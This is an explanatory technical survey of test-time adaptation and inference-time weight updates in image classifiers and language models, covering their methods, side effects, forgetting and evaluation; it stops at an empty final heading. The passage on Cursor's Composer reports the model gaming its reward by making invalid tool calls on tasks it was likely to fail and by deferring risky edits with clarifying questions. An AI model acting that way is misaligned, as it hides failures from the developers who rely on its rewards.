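# Side effects of test-time adaptation and other inference-time updates on deployed models

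## What is an inference-time update, and what counts as a side effect?

An inference-time update is a change to an AI model's weights or activations made after training, while the model is in use or ready for use. Weights are the stored numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes each input. Researchers have built inference-time updates for image classifiers, language models and robot controllers. Most are meant to help a model handle inputs unlike its training data, though some store a new fact or fix a particular fault. Every request uses the same weights, so a change to them that helps with one task can alter answers to unrelated requests.

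Most widely used language models stay fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing the weights makes the evaluation useful because evaluators test the same model that people will use. Once the weights change during use, the test results describe an earlier version of the model, and someone has to find out how far they still apply.

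A model can recall stored facts or reason for longer before answering without being updated. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's model Claude recalls details such as a user's name from last month by looking them up in a separate database, while its weights stay the same. Longer reasoning also leaves the weights unchanged. Activations differ from one input to the next in any model, so they count as updated only when someone deliberately alters them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly excludes the running state that a language model keeps while it generates text, unless feedback rewrites that state. However, the survey counts writing to an external memory as a form of learning, so its category is wider than changes to weights and activations.

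The main reason to give up a fixed model is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. In Niu and colleagues' notation, a shift means that the training distribution p_S(x, y), over inputs x and correct outputs y, differs from the distribution in use, p_T(x, y). In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when fog changes how a stop sign looks but not its correct label. In *label shift*, the proportions of the right answers change but each class looks the same as before, as when a clinic sees far more cases of flu in winter. Real shifts often combine the two. To handle shift, test-time adaptation adjusts the trained model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. Test-time training takes gradient steps (small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces some measured error) on the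 current input, or on examples related to it, before or while the model answers.

### What changes, what drives the change, and how long it lasts

Methods differ most visibly in how much of the model they change. Some of the lightest adjust only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals to a standard average and spread and then apply a learned scale and offset. Adapters, most commonly LoRA, leave a large weight matrix unchanged and add a small trainable correction to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Other methods rewrite selected rows of a matrix, each of which is used to compute one output number, and a few allow every weight in the network to change. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the activations during inference without changing any weights, and its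 effect ends when the operator stops adding that direction.

Fast weights are the part of a model that its designers intend to change during inference. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the language-model method TTT-E2E, which updates blocks in the last quarter of the network as the model works through a text. A passage can influence later predictions because it is still within the span of text the model can attend to, which the paper calls reading. It can also influence them because the model has kept a weight change learned from it, which the paper calls writing. Only writing can affect predictions after the passage has left that span.

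Niu and colleagues find no general advantage in a larger writable part. They advise operators to use the smallest scope that captures the expected shift, and to avoid large lasting updates where the feedback is poor or the update can't be undone. However, an update with a small scope can still have a large effect. A normalisation layer, for example, has few parameters, but every input passes through it.

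The update also needs a signal, some quantity that stands in for "better", and each candidate rests on an assumption that can fail:

- *The model's own confidence.* The update makes predictions on the new inputs more decisive. This works if confident predictions are usually right; if they are not, the update reinforces mistakes.
- *Next-token loss.* A language model measures how badly it predicted each successive piece of the text in front of it, and adjusts to predict better. Any text supplies this signal, but better prediction of a text need not mean better answers about it.
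- *Majority vote.* The model answers the same question many times and treats the commonest answer as correct. The method TTRL turns such a consensus into rewards for reinforcement learning on unlabelled test questions, as *MMLA* (2026) summarises it. Where the attempts share a bias, the vote confirms it.
- *Labelled examples.* People or automatic checks supply the right answers. The signal is closer to the real goal, and someone has to pay for it.
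- *An editor's reasoning.* A person or a language model studies the network, forms a view of what is wrong and writes new values directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), the editor is a language model and the weights are its own. Everything then depends on the diagnosis.

How long an update lasts and how much data it learns from are separate choices. Niu and colleagues distinguish the two. A method may learn from a single input and keep the result for a stream of later ones, or learn from a long sequence of actions and then discard everything it learned. This discarding is called a reset, and it restores the original weights after one input or after a set number of updates. Frequent resets keep an error from spreading to later requests, but they also discard anything useful the model had learned.

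| Method | What changes | Signal | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent (image classifiers) | Scale and offset in normalisation layers | Confidence on a batch of inputs | Reset or kept, as the operator chooses |
| MEMO (image classifiers) | All weights | Confidence averaged over altered copies of one input | Usually reset after each input |
| TTT-E2E (language models) | Blocks in the last quarter of the network | Next-token loss | Carried from one chunk of text to the next |
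| TTRL (language models) | The model's weights | Majority vote | Carried across a set of questions |
| Self-rewriting (language models) | Weights that the model selects | The model's reasoning about its graded answers | Kept |
| Activation steering | Activations | A direction chosen in advance | While switched on |

### What to measure

Gain on the target is the improvement in the cases that prompted the update. The driving signal can improve without it. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 language models of three sizes on invented facts, using a single gradient step on a LoRA adapter. The step raised the probability the models assigned to both the text of the fact and the correct answer to a question about it. The increase was not large enough for the models to produce the right words when they had to answer freely, and they stated the fact zero percent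 of the time.

Generalisation is the gain on similar cases that the update did not use, such as the same fact in a different phrasing or the next photograph from the same foggy camera. It is measured on held-out data, meaning test cases that played no part in making or choosing the update. Song and colleagues argue that any claim of lasting learning needs this kind of evidence, gathered after the original text is no longer available to the model. They classified 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory by the strongest claim that each paper's evidence supported. Most fell short of that standard, though many of those never claimed to meet it. The problem arises when later work cites a lower prediction error as proof of memory.

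Locality is the degree to which an update leaves behaviour outside its target unchanged. If a model learns the name of a company's new chief executive, its arithmetic and its account of the company's history should stay the same. Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by later updates. The two overlap, but locality can be judged after a single change, while forgetting may appear only after hundreds of changes that each looked harmless.

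Stability concerns the whole run of updates. Its worst failure is collapse, in which repeated updates drive a model to useless or nearly constant output. Updates that reward only confidence can allow this, because a classifier that labels every picture "dog" with complete certainty scores perfectly, and the updates won't correct it. Resetting the model interrupts the collapse but doesn't fix bad answers that people have already received.

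A side effect is any change in behaviour that the update was not meant to produce. Some side effects occur inside the target task, where a single accuracy figure doesn't show them. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 requests correctly. An update then corrects 30 of the 300 wrong answers (repairs) but makes 10 of the 700 right answers wrong (regressions), so accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. An update with 20 repairs and no regressions would also give 72%, and so would a far more disruptive one with 120 repairs and 100 regressions.

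The average also doesn't show which users get worse answers. If all ten regressions fall among 40 questions about medicine doses that the model used to answer correctly, accuracy on those questions drops from 100% to 75% even though the average rises. To see this, a tester has to run the same requests before and after the update and compare the answers one by one.

### Representations and localised failures

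A representation is the set of activations in which a network holds information about something while it runs. At each layer, these activations form a long list of numbers. Inputs that share a property, such as being in French, tend to shift this list in a similar way, and researchers can treat the shared shift as a direction in the space of possible lists. How far the activations lie along that direction roughly indicates how strongly the property is present. Properties and directions need not correspond one to one.

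A failure is localised in a representation when changing one small, identifiable part of the representation alone removes or greatly reduces the failure. For example, Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that a team led by Jiajun Fan let a 27-billion-parameter model examine its own failures on mathematics problems. Some of its answers had run out of tokens, the word pieces in which a model writes, before reaching a conclusion. The model found an internal direction that separated these answers from its finished ones and weakened that direction in its weights. Accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen, a net gain of about 32 problems.

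Finding such a direction shows only a correlation, since unfinished answers might also come from harder problems and the direction might track difficulty. The improvement after the edit is stronger evidence because it comes from intervening. But even if the fault lies in one direction, editing that direction may affect other behavior. For example, the direction may also help the model persist with problems that need long solutions, and weakening it would then lose some of those answers. The net figure of 32 does not show how many answers were gained and how many were lost.

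### How far deployed models update in service

The large providers' documentation describes fixed models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the most explicit, states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and that a new version gets a new ID. It adds that the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. A change in a pinned model's behaviour therefore does not necessarily mean that its weights have changed.

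OpenAI offers snapshots, which let developers lock in one version of a model to keep its behaviour consistent. The documentation page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples, as unsupported. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It also provides a "latest" name that switches to a different model with every new release, so an application can receive new weights without any change to its own code. This switch replaces one trained model with another and need not involve learning from the user's requests.

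Updating the weights of frontier models during use was still mostly confined to research in 2026. S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most generative AI deployments freeze their weights during inference, and described TTT-E2E as published NVIDIA research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January that continual learning, in which a model keeps updating from experience, had not reached frontier models at scale.

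The clearest exception comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of live users. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites to check for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

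Composer is a borderline case. A separate training process produces each version, so a request does not change the weights that answer it, and Niu and colleagues would class improvements that come only through such a process as training. But a programmer may be using different weights in the afternoon than in the morning, and faster updates would also face the kinds of side effects seen in Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught the change by monitoring how often the model made edits, and altered the reward.

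## How does a model update itself while in use?

Cursor trains each version of Composer separately and then swaps it in. Test-time methods instead adjust the model that is doing the answering, and most of them use the operation that trained the model in the first place, the gradient step. The method computes a loss, a number that falls as the model does better by some measure. It then works out how the loss would change if each adjustable weight moved slightly. That list of sensitivities is the gradient, and the step moves the weights a short way against it:

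θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights before the step, θ′ for the weights after it, ∇L for the gradient of the loss L, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. In ordinary training, L usually compares the model's output with a known answer. A deployed model normally has no known answer available, so each method must define L using something else.

### Image classifiers

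One option is to give the model a second task whose answers cost nothing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built an image classifier shaped like the letter Y. Its two branches use the same lower layers. One branch names the object in a picture, and the other predicts how far the software has rotated the picture: 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The software does the rotating, so it always knows the right angle. Before deployment, the network trains on both tasks at once. When a new image arrives, the procedure is as follows:

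1. Make randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and rotate them.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which adjust the shared lower layers.
3. Name the object, using the adjusted lower layers and the unchanged object branch.
4. Discard the adjustment, so that the next image starts from the original weights.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps it, on the assumption that the next image will have a similar problem.

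The method depends on training with the rotation task changing the lower layers in a way that also helps with naming objects. On a set of video frames, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, compared with the same network held fixed. Accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues found that most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation. An airplane in open sky also often has no obvious right way up. The developer also has to build the second branch and train it in advance.

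Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, needed neither a second branch nor a gradient. In batch normalisation, which many image networks use, the normalisation layers store a mean and a variance measured on the training images. Fog or blur shifts the internal signals, and the stored values no longer fit. The remedy is to measure the mean μ again on the new images and blend it with the old one:

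μ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(new)

The variance is adjusted in the same way. Here n is the number of new images, and N is the number of new images that the stored value counts for. With N = 16 and n = 8, the stored value keeps two-thirds of the weight. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, this adjustment raised a standard network's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% when the network could use every image with the same corruption. Networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures did not benefit, and the largest of them became slightly less accurate.

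Tent adds a gradient step to the new statistics. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the model's own uncertainty as the loss, measured by the entropy of its prediction:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the possible classes c, and p(c) is the probability the model gives to each. If a classifier gives "dog" 0.7 and "wolf" 0.3, the entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). An even split has the highest entropy possible for two classes, 0.69, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has 0.33. Lowering the entropy therefore pushes the probability of "dog" from 0.7 toward 1.

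The update pushes the prediction in the same direction whether or not the animal is a dog. Let z be the raw score for "dog" minus the raw score for "wolf", so that z is positive when the model prefers "dog", and let p be the resulting probability of "dog". The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), which does not depend on the true label. A step against this slope moves z further from zero, strengthening the model's existing preference. If the animal is a wolf, increasing p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ordinary training loss, −log p(wolf), from 1.20 to 2.30.

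For each batch of images, Tent replaces the normalisation statistics with those of the batch, makes its predictions and takes one gradient step to reduce their average entropy. The step changes only the scale and offset parameters in the normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the network's parameters. By default the step comes after the predictions, so it first affects the next batch. The online version keeps updating for as long as images arrive.

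Wang and colleagues noted that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, assigning all the probability to the most probable class. They averaged the entropy over a batch so that the same parameters had to work for many images. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach, but the model could still collapse to predicting the same class with certainty for every image.

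On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from updating the normalization statistics alone. On a harder shift, where a classifier trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent updates a model to make its predictions more confident, and confidence is a poor guide when most of those predictions are wrong.

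A more recent comparison suggests that most of Tent's accuracy gain comes from the new statistics rather than the gradient step. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested 15 corruptions at five strengths on small images. Averaged over the 75 combinations, new statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points and Tent raised it by 13.29, so the gradient step added about one point. Each method was less accurate than the unadapted model in six or seven combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. The methods did worse in nearly the same combinations, so the new statistics they share are the likely cause.

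### Language models

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes TLM, a method that trains a model on users' questions without the answers. TLM uses next-token loss, which is the average of −log p(token | earlier tokens) over a text and can be computed for any text. It first computes the question's perplexity, which is e raised to the next-token loss. If the perplexity is below e³, or about 20, the model already predicts the question well and TLM skips the update. Otherwise, TLM takes a gradient step on a LoRA adapter, with more weight on questions that the model predicted worse. The adapter carries over from one question to the next.

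It isn't obvious why learning to predict a question should help with its answer. Hu and colleagues' argument uses a first-order approximation, which holds for small steps. After one step on the question x, the log-probability of the right answer y changes by about

η · ∇log p(x) · ∇log p(y | x)

The dot between the two gradients is an inner product, which multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The product is positive when the weight changes that make the question more predictable also tend to make the answer more probable. Hu and colleagues assumed that this holds for closely related questions and answers, then checked the assumption on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the product was zero or positive in 98.75% of cases.

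With the adapter, that family of models gave answers closer to the reference text. On geography questions, a word-overlap score for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.245 to 0.321. Part of that gain may come from matching the style of the reference answers, but accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems with exact answers, also rose from 76.1% to 80.7%. Tent's entropy loss, applied to the same model, lowered all ten scores that Hu and colleagues reported, including the geography score, which fell to 0.078. They attribute this to entropy minimisation ignoring how each token a language model generates depends on the ones before it.

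A few solved examples from the user give the model a better signal. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) turned such examples into a small training set. If a puzzle has three solved cases and one unsolved case, the method hides the answer to the first solved case and asks the model to produce it from the other two, then does the same for the second and third. For grid puzzles, it also rotates, flips and recolours the grids to create more exercises with the same underlying rule. The method then trains a new LoRA adapter on these exercises for a few gradient steps. The model solves the unsolved case using this adapter, with the solved examples still in its prompt. Each new puzzle gets its own adapter.

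The loss in this method covers the answers in each exercise, including those shown as demonstrations, but not the questions. On 80 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, each with its own hidden rule, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. The model solved 11 fewer puzzles when it was trained on each solved case alone, without the others as context.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, updating a model on ten solved examples per task raised average accuracy to 57.8%, from 50.5% when the model saw the same examples only in its prompt. Adding the questions to the loss reduced this to 55.9%, so training on the input text can lower task accuracy. The updates reduced accuracy by at least two points on two tasks, including evaluating true-or-false expressions such as "not True and False", where it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek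 and colleagues suggest that the updates help a model pick up a pattern but help less with step-by-step calculation, though they leave the cause open.

### When the majority is wrong

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, bases its rewards on a majority vote among the model's own answers, so it needs no solved examples. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 64 attempts at a question for each vote. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the winning answer and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the model on 32 of the attempts, making those with above-average reward more probable and the rest less probable. The procedure repeats over the whole set of questions, 80 times for the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, with a new vote on each question every time.

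What this maximises is simple to write down. The reward is 1 exactly when the model answers y\*, so for a given vote the expected reward is

E[reward] = p(y\* | question)

The objective is the probability of the majority answer. The correct answer enters only if it happens to be the same one.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and out of 64 attempts, 30 give 12, 20 give 15 and the other 14 give various other numbers. The vote selects 12, so the 30 attempts that gave 12 earn a reward of 1 and all the others, including the 20 correct ones, earn 0. The update makes 12 more probable and 15 less probable, so the next vote is more likely to select 12 again. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote with each round.

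Zuo and colleagues give a reason why wrong votes may do less damage than this suggests. Suppose the attempts are more scattered: ten give 12, four give the correct answer, 15, and 50 give other numbers. The vote is still wrong, but the 50 other errors earn 0, as they would with the correct label, so 78% of the rewards are right. They call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's vote was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right.

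That second figure, the share of rewards that are correct, can be high even when training pushes the model toward the wrong answer on every question where the vote fails. In the scattered example, only ten wrong attempts earn a reward, and the four correct attempts become less likely along with the other errors. Final accuracy is better evidence for TTRL, and it rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. With repeated voting, another model's average accuracy also finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its first majority vote, presumably because it learned methods from questions where the majority was right that worked on others. The gains shrink as the questions get harder. Zuo and colleagues split a set of 500 problems into five levels of difficulty, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

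Taking more samples does not solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a vote can fail. The sample may misrepresent the model's usual answer, or the usual answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let the model be right with probability ½ − γ on each attempt, where γ is positive, so that it is wrong more often than right. With m attempts, the probability that the majority is wrong is at least

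1 − exp(−2mγ²)

For a model that is right 40% of the time, γ is 0.1, and more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. The vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 65 attempts and at least 99% of the time with 257.

Even when a model's attempts at a question strongly agree, the majority answer can be wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, which should remove noise from close votes but not errors that the attempts share. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is not always the most common one, especially on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may reflect a systematic error. Correcting such errors requires information from outside the vote, such as the result of a calculation run in a separate tool.

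### Models trained to be updated

Except for the Y-shaped classifier, all the methods so far update a network that wasn't trained to be updated. Other designs build the update into the architecture.

A TTT layer is the most compact example. Many networks for text carry a running state, a set of numbers that summarises what they have read. In a TTT layer, that state is itself a small weight matrix W, and reading a token means training W a little. The layer turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and W has to produce the value when it receives the key. In a common form, the loss is ½‖Wk − v‖², the squared error of that recall, and one gradient step gives

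W′ = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

The layer retrieves what it stored by multiplying W by a later token's key. Storing a new value v under key k also changes the output for any other key k′ by η(v − Wk)(k · k′). If the two keys are orthogonal, k · k′ is zero and the output for k′ stays the same. Otherwise, it changes in proportion to k · k′. The loss for the new token does not include k′, so it does not penalize this change.

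TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues introduced in 2025, updates ordinary parts of a language model instead of a special layer. The smallest version examined in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* has 125 million parameters and can attend to 8,192 tokens at a time. After every 1,024 tokens, the model computes its next-token loss on that chunk and takes one gradient step of capped size. The step changes feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, in the last three layers. The model then uses the changed weights to process the next chunk.

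*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) aims to give existing language models a similar ability without adding new layers. The method uses the final matrix in the model's feed-forward blocks as fast weights. It updates them chunk by chunk, using a training target built around predicting the next token.

TTT-E2E also meta-learns its starting weights, meaning that its developers choose them for how well the model does after it has updated. Ordinary training looks for weights W₀ that predict text well as they stand. Meta-learning runs the updates during training and minimises the loss along the way:

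minimise over W₀: L(chunk 1; W₀) + L(chunk 2; W₁) + L(chunk 3; W₂) + …

The model updates W after each chunk by taking a gradient step on that chunk. Suppose one set of starting weights has a loss of 2.00 on the next chunk before an update and 1.95 after it, while another has 2.10 before and 1.80 after. Ordinary training favours the first set because its loss is lower before the update, whereas meta-learning favours the second because its loss is lower afterwards. Meta-learning measures the loss after each step on text that wasn't used in that step, so it favours starting weights whose updates also improve predictions on the rest of the document.

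This preparation covers only the kinds of text and update that training included. On eleven streams of human-written text, keeping the updates lowered the loss of TTT-E2E by 0.034 nats per token, compared with making none. The same updates can do harm when the model learns from text it wrote. Meta-learning also isn't essential for a gain on real text, since plain gradient updates lowered the loss of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, by up to 0.168 nats.

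### What the loss functions leave out

Suppose an operator adapts a language model to geography questions and wants to know what happens to its arithmetic. Write L for the loss that drives the update and A for the loss on arithmetic. For a small step, the same approximation that Hu and colleagues used gives

A(θ′) ≈ A(θ) − η · ∇A(θ) · ∇L(θ)

Arithmetic improves if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, making their inner product positive, and gets worse if they point in broadly opposite directions, making it negative. To this approximation, arithmetic stays the same only if the inner product is zero. For example, if a model has two weights, with ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇A = (−1, 2), the inner product is −3 + 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers L by 0.1 and raises A by 0.01.

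No part of the update measures A. Tent's loss is the entropy of predictions on the current batch. The Y-shaped classifier uses the rotation error on the current image, TLM uses the next-token loss on the question, and the few-example adapter uses the loss on the answers in its exercises. TTRL maximises the probability of the majority answer to the questions in its set. In each case, L depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs at hand. Two sets of updated weights that do equally well on those inputs have the same L, even if the model can still add with only one of them. Meta-learning takes account of a wider range of text, but only when developers choose the starting weights. Once the model is in use, the loss for each step covers only the current chunk.

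Arithmetic need not suffer from the missing term, because the two gradients may point in similar directions, as they do for many related tasks. Sun and colleagues proved that, for bowl-shaped losses, a small enough step on the side task improves the main task whenever the inner product of their gradients is sufficiently positive. The network's losses are not bowl-shaped, but across 75 sets of corrupted images the average inner product still had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement. However, the network had trained on those two tasks together, using the same images. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues chose their loss so that its gradient would align with that of any task beyond the target.

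Updating fewer weights limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. Only the weights that change contribute to the inner product, so updating just an adapter or a few normalisation parameters leaves fewer terms in the sum, but the sum can still be negative.

To protect other behaviour, a developer has to add a term for it:

total loss = L + λR

R is a penalty for unwanted change, and λ sets its strength. EATA, a method related to Tent, penalises each normalisation parameter for moving away from its original value, with a larger penalty for parameters that matter more to the original task. In their version of EATA, Guha Majumdar and Saha estimated that importance from 4,000 clean images, so the penalty protects the parameters that matter for those images. Experiments are needed to determine how well such penalties prevent forgetting over long runs.

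Reinforcement learning often includes a different penalty, on the distance between the new model's distribution of answers and the old one's. In the standard form, which Wang and colleagues give in their analysis of majority voting, this distance is averaged over the same questions that supply the rewards, so the penalty discourages the model from changing its answers to those questions too much. If none of them involves arithmetic, the penalty does not measure changes in the model's arithmetic. To measure those changes, the developer would have to add arithmetic questions to the set used to compute the penalty.

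## Does an update made for one input help on others?

The effect of an update on inputs outside its loss can only be found by running the updated model on them. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) did this for two image classifiers. Before classifying an image, the method briefly trains the classifier on the training images most similar to that image. This raised accuracy on the images the updates were made for. When the researchers tested some of the updated versions on the whole test set, accuracy fell slightly for one classifier and by more than 60 percentage points for the other.

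### Why a small model gains by specialising

Most test-time adaptation is a response to distribution shift, but Hübotter and colleagues asked why extra training helps even without a shift, when the update uses only examples the model has already seen. They argue that the model is underparameterised, meaning too small to represent everything it needs at once, so its weights are a compromise. Training on examples like the current input adjusts the weights to suit that input, but the model loses some knowledge the input doesn't need. A larger model's weights are less of a compromise, so the gain should shrink as models grow and mostly disappear once they are overparameterised, with capacity to spare.

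The formal version treats concepts as directions in the model's activations. Each input x has a list Φ(x) of d₁ concept strengths, and all but s of them are zero. A photograph of a dog on a beach might involve fur, sand and a dozen other concepts out of thousands. The right answer is a weighted sum of those strengths:

f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), w⟩

The network has only d₂ features in which to hold this list, and d₂ is much smaller than d₁, so the concepts have to overlap. Three main assumptions then make local training work:

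- Inputs with similar features also have similar concepts.
- Within a small neighbourhood of similar inputs, a few concepts are enough to give the right answer.
- Local training finds a solution that relies on only a few concepts.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, training on k neighbours gives a squared error of at most on the order of σ² · s · log(d₁/s)/k, where σ² measures the noise in the labels. This bound grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, d₁, so a few dozen examples can be enough even when the model has thousands of concepts.

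To check the assumptions, Hübotter and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active concepts. It converted the 512 features of each ImageNet photograph into 16 active concepts, out of 4,096 possible ones. In a typical neighbourhood of 50 images, about 180 concepts were active in at least one image, but a local classifier that could choose among them needed only about 40. This classifier scored 72.64%, almost the same as local training on the ordinary features (72.56%).

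This evidence supports the second assumption better than the third. The two local classifiers disagreed on about 11% of images, far more than the 1.3 points that local training added to the global model's accuracy. The proof is also for a version of local training that is forced to use few concepts, and the real procedure has no such constraint.

### A simplified regression

Hübotter and colleagues also constructed a case in which a single global model must fail. Inputs fall into d₁ equally common groups with one concept each, and the right answer is always 1. The features of each group are a random direction in d₂ dimensions. The best linear model for all the groups together has an expected squared error of

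1 − d₂/d₁

With 1,000 groups and 100 features, the error is 0.9, only slightly below the error of 1 from always answering 0. A linear model trained on one group has zero error on that group.

The derivation gives the same error whether the answer is constant or an even mix of 1 and −1. The mix seems a fairer test, because a model that could add a fixed offset would solve the constant case at once, but the offset would hardly help with the mix.

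The paper's result covers the global model and the target group, but the same set-up also determines the error on the other groups. If training starts from zero and finds the smallest weights that fit one group, the expected error on each of the others is 1 + 1/d₂, or 1.01, which is worse than the global model's 0.90. If training instead starts from the global model and makes the smallest change that corrects the one group, the average error rises only from 0.90 to about 0.91. Both updates fit the target group perfectly, but the second increases error less on the other groups because it stays closer to the global weights.

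### What the local classifiers do elsewhere

The image experiments used MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which has 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. Local training gave each test image its own head, the final linear layer that turns features into class scores. It started from the global model and left the other layers unchanged.

| What was scored | MNIST | ImageNet |
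|---|---|---|
| Global model on the whole test set | 98.57% | 78.33% |
| Each local head on the one test image it was made for | 99.01% | 79.39% |
| Local heads on the neighbours they trained on | 100.00% | 95.19% |
| Ten local heads, each on the whole test set | 36.38% | 77.04% |

The 99.01% accuracy combines the results of 10,000 heads that each classified one digit, so it is not the accuracy of any single model. The scores on the neighbours are training accuracy, which shows how closely the heads fitted their examples and is not evidence of generalisation. Only the last row measures how an update affects performance on other inputs.

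That row is based on ten randomly chosen heads per dataset. The reported standard errors, 0.16 and 0.06 points, are what one would expect from 100,000 and 500,000 independent predictions (ten heads times the number of test images), so they give little information about how much the heads differ. Another ten MNIST heads might average well above or below 36%, but a drop of 62 points is too large to explain by an unlucky choice of heads.

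The gains of 44 digits and about 530 photographs on the target images are net of any regressions. Hübotter and colleagues did find one side effect on these images. Local training raised accuracy but worsened the average cross-entropy, meaning that the model assigned less probability to the labelled answer. The loss improved once they excluded images that both the global and the local model got wrong, and they blame noisy labels. However, that filter would also exclude hard images with correct labels, on which local training may have made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

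### Why the cost was severe for digits and slight for photographs

Hübotter and colleagues do not explain why the heads lost 62 points on MNIST and only 1.3 on ImageNet. ImageNet had the larger gain but the smaller drop, so the size of the gain does not predict the size of the drop.

The most likely reason is that each neighbourhood contains mostly one class. The digit classifier separates the digits almost perfectly, so the nearest neighbours of a 7 are probably nearly all 7s. A head can fit them by predicting "7" for every input, and the loss does not penalise this. A head that always predicted the same digit would score about 10% on the whole test set, so an average of 36% suggests that the heads strongly favour one digit but still classify some of the others correctly.

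A photograph's neighbourhood is probably more varied. The ImageNet heads trained on 600 neighbours, and a global accuracy of 78% implies that many classes lie close together. To fit a mixture of similar dog breeds, a head has to keep telling them apart. Hundreds of the head's other classes don't appear in the neighbourhood. If training lowers all their scores by similar amounts, their order stays the same, and the head can still tell a truck from a bus.

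The amount of training may also matter, as it does in the regression example. The ImageNet heads took 50 steps and did not fit all their neighbours. Heads in the paper's MNIST experiments made between 50 and 500 passes over their neighbours, and the heads in the table fitted theirs completely. Adding a few examples of every digit to each MNIST neighbourhood, with the training otherwise unchanged, could separate the two explanations. If accuracy on the whole test set recovered, the mix of classes had caused the drop.

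### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

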